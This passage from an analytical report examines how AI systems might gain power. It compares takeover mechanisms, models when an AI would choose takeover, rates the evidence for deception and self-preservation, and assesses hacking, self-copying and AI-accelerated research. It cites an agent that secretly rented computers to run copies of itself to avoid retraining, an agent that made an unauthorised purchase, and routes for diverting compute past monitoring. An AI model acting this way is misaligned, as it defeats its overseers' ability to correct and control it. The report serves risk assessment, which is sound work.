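Carlsmith splits Bostrom's social manipulation into human labour and social influence, and gives separate entries to compute, infrastructure and destructive capacity. He adds coordination, as well as secrecy, which Bostrom treats as a phase of the takeover. Carlsmith omits strategizing because his definition of the systems he discusses already includes planning and strategic awareness. An analyst who used his list for simpler systems would have to add strategizing.

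In 2022, 80,000 Hours merged compute into capability enhancement and dropped infrastructure, secrecy and coordination as separate entries. It still discussed deception under persuasion, and observed that an AI good at deceiving people would find every other technique easier to use. That is a good argument for listing deception separately, as a multiplier of the other techniques.

The 2026 profile restores the multipliers and adds patience, which Carlsmith discusses in another part of his report. He warns there that AI systems might behave well long after deployment because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk. The profile also gives more weight to economic dependence, which has no entry in any of the earlier lists and was the decisive mechanism in the freight case. It barely mentions political influence, and it groups four of Carlsmith's mechanisms under the single heading of technology.

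These differences follow from where each writer begins. Bostrom's AI starts out as only software and has to obtain everything else, so he emphasises skills. The AI workers in the 2026 profile already do most of the world's work, so they have less need to break into systems or raise initial funds. Carlsmith does not specify a starting point, so his list is the most useful of the four as a general checklist, but he cannot say which mechanisms would come first.

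Some other lists include properties of a system as well as the means it could use to gain power. Uuk and colleagues reviewed evidence on properties such as agency, persuasion, situational awareness and autonomous replication (a system's ability to create and maintain copies of itself). Of these, only persuasion is clearly a means of gaining power over people. Situational awareness, a system's understanding of itself and its circumstances, helps it choose among means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists agency, a property, alongside means such as cyberattacks and the ability to earn or seize money. Both kinds of list are useful, but combining them would count some things twice. For example, replication requires computers, which Carlsmith already covers under compute.

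### Better than humans, or capable of anything

Carlsmith warns against assuming that an AI that is better than any human at hacking can hack anything. A system's abilities, whether in one field or in many, could fall anywhere between outperforming people and doing everything that physics allows. For example, an AI might be the best negotiator in the world and still fail to persuade a bank to hand over its reserves.

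He also warns against the opposite mistake of declaring something impossible too quickly, since people can't foresee every option open to a system more capable than they are. Bostrom relies heavily on this point. He thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so he treats the scenarios people invent as the minimum it could do. This reasoning makes his view hard to test, because whenever somebody finds a flaw in a scenario, a defender can reply that the AI would have thought of something better.

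A reader of the 2022 article by 80,000 Hours objected to one of its stories, in which an AI seems perfectly safe until everyone in the world suddenly dies. The reader argued that no plan in history has worked so perfectly, and that the AI would make mistakes because knowledge comes from testing and nobody can rehearse the conquest of humanity. This objection is strong against that story but much weaker against slower ones, in which a system can make small mistakes and learn from them.

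Rivalry among AI systems does not guarantee that people are safe, because systems that compete with one another could still leave humans with no influence. This holds even if the reader is right, in a separate reply to the slow scenarios, that other AIs with different goals would have time to appear and that the rivals would fight each other or attack humanity too early.

More intelligence might also bring less power than Bostrom assumes. He argues that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have slightly more abilities than those of other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis answers that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be to a human as a human is to a beetle or a worm. Davis asks whether the gap might be more like the one between an elephant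 and a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not dominate the Earth.

### The strength of the opposition

Bostrom defines superpowers as relative. A system has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so no two systems can have the same superpower at once. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler warns that readers easily overlook this. He uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, and "superpower" only for one that far exceeds everyone else's at the time.

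An AI that could find security flaws a thousand times faster than the best human team would have a supercapability. If no other AI could do this, the ability might also be a superpower. But if software companies had equally good AI checking their programs before release, the same AI, with the same ability, might find very little left to exploit.

Bostrom and Drexler disagree about which case is more likely. Bostrom thinks that if progress is fast, a project with a modest lead could pull far ahead in ability. In his example, one project starts six months before its rival. Each needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the rival's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement.

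Drexler thinks people could have superintelligent tools before anyone builds dangerous superintelligent agents. They could use those tools to prepare, by having AI teams attack and defend trial security systems, then putting the best defences in place along with surveillance and physical protection. He writes that a well-prepared world "need not be vulnerable to subsequent takeover". This conclusion depends on people preparing, but Drexler sets aside whether they would choose to, and he accepts that his analysis raises more questions than it can explore.

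Carlsmith takes a position between them. He does not assume that one system will get far ahead of the others, and he expects future societies to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and containing bad behaviour by AI, partly because they will have AI of their own. But if making an AI safe also makes it slower, weaker or more expensive, defenders might be at a disadvantage, because careful people would be using inferior systems against an opponent without those safety constraints.

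The opposition an AI faces also depends on timing. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the AI down. If the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, removing it could be extremely difficult. A judgement about hacking, or any other mechanism, therefore needs to specify a date and an opponent. Breaking into a small port company with old software would probably be much easier than breaking into a bank whose own AI has spent months looking for the flaws an attacker would use.

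## Choosing scales for plausibility and severity

An analyst who calls hacking a plausible way for AI to gain power could mean that a system has the skill to break into a bank, that it would choose to, or that the bank's defences would fail. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Severity ratings are also ambiguous, because some analysts call a loss of $100 billion catastrophic, while others reserve the word for events that affect a tenth of humanity.

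### Three questions about plausibility

An analyst can rate the plausibility of a mechanism by asking:

- Could the system do it? The answer depends on its capability.
- Would it choose to? The answer depends on its propensity, which reflects its goals and its alternatives.
- Would circumstances let it succeed? The answer depends on what the system can reach and who opposes it.

In the freight case, all three answers were yes. The agent knew how to rent computers, it had a reason to because its managers planned to retrain it, and neither the company nor the rental firm checked what it was doing. If any answer had been no, the agent would not have run its copies. A mechanism is therefore only as plausible as the weakest of the three answers, and averaging them would be misleading.

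Evaluators can test capability by giving a model a task, although the model may do badly on purpose or because of a poor prompt. Propensity is harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Analysts have to look outside the model to judge circumstances.

Researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and companies start by examining where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that answers someone's email has to send messages, but it doesn't need access to the whole internet or permission to delete messages.

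### When an AI would choose to seek power

Carlsmith examines whether an AI would choose to seek power in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He focuses on the extreme case of an AI that tries to take over the world, but thinks the framework also covers milder behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. He assumes that the AI acts rationally by its own standards and has a fairly accurate idea of its chances of success.

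Four of his conditions concern the AI's ability to act as an agent. It must be capable of agentic planning, and that planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. It must also consider plans that involve taking over, which people don't normally do when pursuing an ordinary goal such as getting coffee.

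Two more conditions concern the AI's goals. It must care about causing some outcome in the world, and care for long enough that a takeover could succeed and help. An AI that has to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the usual arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future.

An AI that met all six conditions would still have to prefer its best takeover plan to its best harmless alternative. Carlsmith names five factors in that choice:

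- the value it places on the harmless alternative (A)
- the value it places on having taken over (S)
- its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing (D)
- its chance of success (p)
- the value it places on a failed attempt, which could be very low (F)

He treats the choice as roughly a comparison of expected values. He gives no formula and doesn't assume that the factors combine simply, but a simplified version shows how they trade off. The AI attempts a takeover when

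p(S − D) + (1 − p)F > A

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and the AI doesn't object to any of the steps. If the harmless alternative is worth 90, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 90%. If the alternative is worth 10, any chance above 10% is enough.

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk, including Bostrom's, largely avoid these trade-offs by assuming that some AI could take over very easily, by a wide variety of methods. When success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, so even a slight preference for takeover is enough. With many methods available, an AI with a strong aversion to killing could choose one that didn't require it. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can check and recheck that it has made one. Carlsmith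 points out that this plan would be less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

If takeover is difficult, the available mechanisms affect what an AI would choose as well as what it could achieve. For example, if the only workable methods were hacking data centres and lying to people, developers who managed to train a strong aversion to both might remove the AI's reason to attempt takeover. Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting such details.

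Readers of the essay disagreed about how attractive the harmless alternative would be to an AI. One argued that an AI could gather wealth lawfully by selling its services, while a violent takeover would be costly, might fail, and would give humans and other AIs a reason to fight back. Another replied that a takeover need not be violent or unlawful, since AIs might spread an ideology that led people to submit to them voluntarily. A third expected AI and human values to overlap so little that an AI would find the harmless alternative almost worthless.

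The strength of motive an AI would need probably differs from one mechanism to another. An AI that earns money lawfully risks little and has few inhibitions to overcome, so a weak motive could be enough. An AI would need a much stronger motive to use a weapon, because failure could mean its destruction.

### Rating the evidence

Uuk and colleagues offer the most systematic plausibility scale in this field. The 19 studies they reviewed tested AI systems for eight properties that published accounts describe as necessary for loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of a study and a property. The review mainly covers capability, because there is little research on propensity, and it does not assess whether safeguards would stop a capable system.

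Three of the authors independently scored each pair on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity: does the test measure the property it claims to measure? A model that recognises a test question may simply have memorised it.
- Content validity: does the test cover the whole property or only a narrow part?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the test?

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A study with any "insufficient" score counts as speculative. Otherwise, a study with at least two "reasonable" scores makes the property "highly plausible", and one with mostly "caution" scores makes it "weakly plausible". If the evidence points against the property, the labels become "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible".

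For example, Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models engage in specification gaming. Uuk and colleagues rated that study as follows:

1. On construct validity, two raters chose "reasonable" and one chose "insufficient", so the score is "reasonable".
2. On content validity, all three chose "caution".
3. On external validity, two chose "caution" and one chose "insufficient", so the score is "caution".
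4. No "insufficient" score survived the vote, so the study is not speculative. It has only one "reasonable" score, so its evidence is weak.
5. The study found the behaviour, so the result is "weakly plausible".

One more vote for "insufficient" on either construct or external validity would have made the study speculative.

The next step combines the studies of each property. A property is rated "highly plausible" only if at least one study receives that label and no study rated weak or better supports the opposite conclusion. The same rule applies to "highly implausible". A study by Phuong and colleagues gave highly rated evidence against situational awareness, but two weaker studies supported it, so the property was rated "weakly implausible". Autonomous replication had one weak study on each side and was rated "speculative".

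Uuk and colleagues also worked out how the ratings might change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient:

| Property | Studies | Stricter | Published rating | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
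| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (a form of specification gaming) | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

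Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" summarises this column of published ratings. They did not calculate it from the eight properties, because nobody knows how the properties combine or whether a system with all of them could escape control.

The label describes the evidence, so turning it into a probability such as 10% would be a mistake. A blurred X-ray is weak evidence of a broken bone, but the bone may well be broken. Uuk and colleagues rated evidence partly because most of the studies give no probabilities and any exact figure would be hard to justify.

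All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores and split two to one on 29. They would often have agreed by chance, because 79% of all individual ratings were "caution". Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A different statistic, which suits lopsided ratings better, gives 0.67. The raters had also seen some of the same AI-generated criticisms of the studies, so their judgements were not fully independent.

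The scale also distinguishes poorly between properties, because nearly all of them fall in the middle category. And a property can be rated "speculative" either because the studies are badly flawed or because decent studies conflict. A new scale would be better if it separated these two cases.

The ratings also come from a review that covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so they exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues describe the systems they assessed as a generation behind the most capable ones. Their verdict on situational awareness, in particular, is not a judgement about the models of late 2026.

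### Severity and persistence

To clarify what people mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the researchers to estimate its cost. They plotted these 12 by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm.

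The graph shows three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. In one real case, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without permission when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the four strict ones all end in human extinction.

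Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at a loss of $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios falls below the line, and they conclude that "loss of control" should not cover deviations. But people who write about the dangers of future AI have little reason to describe small losses in detail, so the absence of such scenarios may reflect what they choose to write about more than where loss of control begins.

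### Economic loss as a measure of severity

Stix and colleagues measured severity by economic loss, using existing estimates or rough calculations of their own:

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An AI steals money and bribes people to approve its work | The story mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion |
| AI email assistants make people anxious and distrustful | A year's medical costs if one more US adult in 100 has an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion |
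| AI systems cause long blackouts | 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and US goes unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | The cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 per life | $120 trillion |
| Humanity goes extinct | The average of total world wealth and an earlier estimate that used $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion |

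Measuring severity in money has two advantages. Researchers have already estimated the cost of many wars, pandemics and hurricanes, and a common unit makes a blackout comparable with a theft. But some of the estimates are very loose. For a scenario in which a security AI paralyses US infrastructure, Stix and colleagues estimated the cost by imagining a hurricane hitting the whole country. They got $1.28 trillion using Hurricane Sandy as the model and $25.4 trillion, about twenty times as much, using Hurricane Maria.

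A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same figure for persistence as for severity, so all 12 scenarios lie along one diagonal line and the graph shows only one measurement. A short, devastating war and a slow decline that nobody can stop would appear at the same point if they cost the same. Stix and colleagues believe the two measures nearly coincide for these scenarios, but they accept that cost may not be the best proxy and suggest effects on health or wellbeing as alternatives.

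The scale also compresses differences at the top. To fit all the costs on one graph, it uses a logarithm to convert them to scores out of 100, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The $3 billion theft scores 64, the lethal virus 96 and extinction 100. Even in plain dollars, extinction costs only four and a half times as much as the virus. But the survivors of a pandemic could rebuild, while extinction would leave no survivors. A price based on present wealth and lives leaves out the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

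Economic loss is the least suitable measure of severity for disempowerment, because an AI takeover that left everyone alive and prosperous might cause no economic loss. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain, yet two of their four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment. In one of these, Carlsmith describes destruction, coercion and even extinction as one possible way of disempowering people, but the graph plots his scenario at the full economic loss assigned to extinction.

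### Where to draw the lines

Analysts use very different thresholds for serious harm:

- Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts, count more than one million deaths or $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic", the highest of five levels.
- Carlsmith sets his fourth premise at more than $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
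- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population across a wide area but allows eventual recovery.
- Carlsmith sets his fifth premise at the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans.
- Stix and colleagues give human extinction as their main example of strict loss of control.

Covid-19 cost roughly $14 trillion, which exceeds both dollar thresholds in this list. So one analyst can call a scenario "catastrophic" even if it falls far short of what another considers an existential catastrophe. Comparing two estimates of catastrophic risk therefore requires checking which threshold each one uses.

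Thresholds that combine deaths and money also put an implicit price on life. A threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion implies $100,000 per death. At the $50,000 per death that Stix and colleagues use, one million deaths would equal $50 billion, and it would take 20 million deaths to reach Carlsmith's $1 trillion. Saeri and colleagues warn that the harms they place at the same level may not be equally bad. Their top level includes both one million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule, but they suggest that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

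Extinction, the highest threshold, needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors. An argument that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. An argument that AI would disempower humanity has to explain instead why people could never regain their influence.

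### Disempowerment without deaths

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gives it a probability of 95%, assuming the first five premises are true, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much.

The case for doubt is that AI systems might create a good future without humans in charge. Carlsmith considers several reasons why they might. Intelligent beings might all come to share the same, correct values, or find that cooperation serves them best. The AI systems might also be conscious and lead happy lives, or be partly aligned with human values. The last two reasons matter because the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Carlsmith follows, counts any new kind of moral agent as part of "humanity".

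Carlsmith rejects the idea that intelligence alone leads to correct values, since a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He takes cooperation more seriously, but thinks it unwise to rely on when AI systems are much more powerful than people and have less to gain from treating people well. He barely explores whether the AI systems' own happiness could make up for the loss.

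Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but it is unclear how to define potential. If it means the best future that remains possible, a world ruled by AI might keep all of it, because the AI could still choose to create a wonderful future, however unlikely that was. Measuring potential by the expected value of the future avoids this problem, but then learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought would count as an existential catastrophe, although nothing had happened. Carlsmith and Ord both leave the matter unresolved.

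*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a practical reason to side with the 95%. It argues that if AI gradually displaces people from the economy and government, they might become unable to get even what they need to survive. If so, disempowerment that causes no deaths at first may cause them later.

Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, provided people choose to do so knowingly. His premise concerns a loss of power that nobody chose. Even so, 95% seems high for a question that depends on unsettled views about consciousness and value. A reader who preferred 50% would cut Carlsmith's final estimate almost in half. Recording disempowerment separately from extinction lets readers apply their own view of how bad disempowerment would be.

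### A table for rating mechanisms

A workable scale can borrow from these schemes and avoid some of their faults. It would rate the support for each of the three plausibility questions, using labels that are not probabilities. Support is strong if the thing has happened in real use or if several realistic tests agree. It is moderate if it comes from artificial tests or close human parallels, weak if it comes from argument alone, and mixed if good evidence conflicts.

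Severity needs two columns, because one number can't show both the size of a harm and how long it lasts. In the first column, harm is limited if it causes no more than one million deaths and $100 billion in losses, catastrophic if it exceeds either figure, and global if nearly everyone dies or loses their influence over the future. In the second, harm is easy to reverse, hard to reverse or permanent. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's sixth premise would count harm that is both global and permanent as an existential catastrophe.

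Each rating applies to one mechanism used alone, against a stated opponent at a stated date. The two multipliers, secrecy and coordination, have no rows.

| Mechanism | Could it? | Would it? | Would it succeed? | Scale of harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | | | | | |
| Compute | | | | | |
| Capability enhancement | | | | | |
| Financial resources | | | | | |
| Human labour | | | | | |
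| Social influence | | | | | |
| Automated infrastructure | | | | | |
| Technology development | | | | | |
| Destructive capacity | | | | | |

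## Assessing hacking, computing power and AI research

The first three rows of the table are hacking, compute and capability enhancement. A system could use each of them to get the others. For example, it could take over computers by hacking, run experiments on them to improve its own abilities, and then hack better. AI systems made large advances in hacking and AI research during 2026, but mostly while doing what people asked. Criminals chose the targets and researchers set the tasks. This evidence helps show whether a system could use a mechanism, and sometimes whether it would succeed, but not whether it would choose to use it.

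### Hacking

Hacking could help an AI escape from its developer, steal money and take over computers, and in tests the best models are now very good at it. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are practice networks that people and AI systems can attack without harming anyone. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the institute's hardest range by 1 December 2026, although the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. As a result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. Real networks are less forgiving than practice ones, because a mistake can alert the police or lose the attacker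 its only chance.

AI is also helping to find flaws in software that people use every day. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October. Horne says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though these totals presumably include flaws that people found without it.

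Criminals are also using AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many attackers use software that security teams designed to test their own defences. They run it on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. This software works faster than a human attacker, searches more thoroughly, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run against many targets. One such tool was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

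However, the NCSC found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their attacks were easy to detect. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This helps to explain why two of the agency's warnings seem to conflict. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws that companies were discovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise. Both can be true, because the attackers were mostly finding forgotten passwords and unprotected systems that had been there for years, rather than using newly discovered flaws.

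The NCSC's reassuring view of good practice has limits. The agency can only judge attacks that somebody noticed, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. It warns that future tools may be quieter. A power-seeking AI would have a strong reason to avoid detection, so the attacks of autumn 2026 may be a poor guide to how it would behave. Many organisations also don't follow good practice, and an AI looking for money or computers would only need to break into enough of them.

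AI that finds flaws in software can help both attackers, who use the flaws to break in, and the software's makers, who repair them. Makers have some advantages, since they can search their own code before release and protect every customer with a single repair. But the repair only protects customers who install it, and publishing it can draw attackers' attention to the flaw. Faster discovery may therefore make careful organisations safer and careless ones less safe. The NCSC now advises IT teams to install repairs within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet.

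Attackers may gain more from AI than defenders for now. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects this because defensive AI that acts without human approval is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten, but a hospital can't use a defensive system that even occasionally shuts down its computers by mistake.

### Computing power and self-copying

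Computers are more useful to an AI than to a human thief because an AI can use them to store and run copies of itself. A backup copy would let it survive an attempt to delete it. A running copy would also give it more labour, but each one needs its own share of computing power. An AI with a thousand backups but only enough hardware to run one can do no more work than a single copy.

To copy itself without help, a model has to obtain its own weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behavior), find computers to run the copy, start it and keep it running. RepliBench, a set of tests that the AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures these abilities separately. The best models at the time could complete many of the individual tasks, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

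The evidence behind Uuk and colleagues' "speculative" rating is about as old. Newer models are much better at hacking and long coding tasks, so the old results probably understate what the best systems can now do. But completing each step in a test is easier than completing all of them in order while the developer tries to stop the model.

Running a frontier model outside its developer would also take specialised hardware. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill 1,000 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, plus some memory for intermediate results. The chips also have to exchange data very quickly. Thousands of hacked home computers would be a poor substitute because they would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

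The hardware costs money to run. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and that agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. Dividing the two gives about $420 for eight hours of an agent's work. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average, and an AI that rented its own hardware might pay less than the list price. At that rate, one copy working around the clock would cost about $460,000 a year. If the agent in the freight case ran ten such copies, it would have to divert $4.6 million a year until they started earning money.

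An AI could avoid some of these obstacles by starting from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, but open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. A stolen copy of a closed model would also fall behind over time, because its developer would train better models using far more compute.

A misaligned system might therefore do better to stay where it is. Its developer's data centres have the most computing power, and agents that work there already have permission to use some of it. To take a little more for its own purposes, the system would have to get past the developer's monitoring, but it would not need to escape, rent servers or find a buyer for its services.

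### AI research

How well current systems can do AI research is now a matter of measurement, because AI companies use them for it every day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

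Some of the improvement may have come from OpenAI's researchers getting better at choosing tasks that agents can do, since they changed which tasks they handed over. In interviews they criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". When discussing the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

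A success rate of 46% is useful to a researcher who can check the result and try again, but it would be less useful to an AI working alone. If a project requires five tasks in a row and each succeeds 46% of the time, the project succeeds about 2% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and the AI doesn't notice them. An AI that could catch and correct its own mistakes would do much better, but catching mistakes can be difficult even in mathematics. OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

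Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind this estimate.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Agents can complete many tasks without speeding up progress much, if those tasks were not what was holding research back. To look for an effect on progress itself, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

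The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
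| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Data from unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

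METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

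AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's finding, which concerns tasks with clear answers. METR is uncertain how far its finding applies to messier work, such as choosing a research direction or running a business. It also did not find that AI could improve itself without people. Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

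### The feedback argument

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. This feedback could produce sudden, enormous gains in capability, but it could also die out, because the easiest discoveries are usually made first.

When AI speeds up AI research, the time between generations shrinks only if research speed grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, but the next takes one and a half times as much work to create. If the first generation took 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the third takes less than 7. If each generation instead makes research only one and a half times as fast, and the next takes twice as much work, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21.

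Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks progress could compound very rapidly. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts by working out how much AI must already be helping researchers:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute used in training and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
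2. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress depends on the square root of labour. Tripling its speed with the same computers would take nine times the labour, so the range becomes four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore requires more and more labour, and Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying it by about ten.

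Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra compares ten times the labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times the staff would achieve less, since large teams waste effort on coordination. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

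Such extrapolations assume that nothing slows the process down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't examine the reasons for this finding.

### Compute as a limit on research

Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. A researcher with ten times as many ideas still needs computers to find out which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

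speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Accounting for that brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because compute for experiments is a separate expense from a model's final training.

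The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If a company buys more computers because AI has given it more ideas to test, AI is partly responsible for the result. But the distinction matters to governments, because if research compute drives much of the acceleration, limiting it would slow progress. Tadepalli favours rules that limit it.

The limit would be much tighter for an AI working in secret. A company can respond to better AI researchers by building another data centre, which a group of escaped copies probably couldn't do. If the copies matched the company's research labour but had 1% of its research compute, Tadepalli's formula implies that they would make progress at about an eighth of the company's speed. They would also struggle to match the labour, since AI researchers need computers to think as well as to run experiments.

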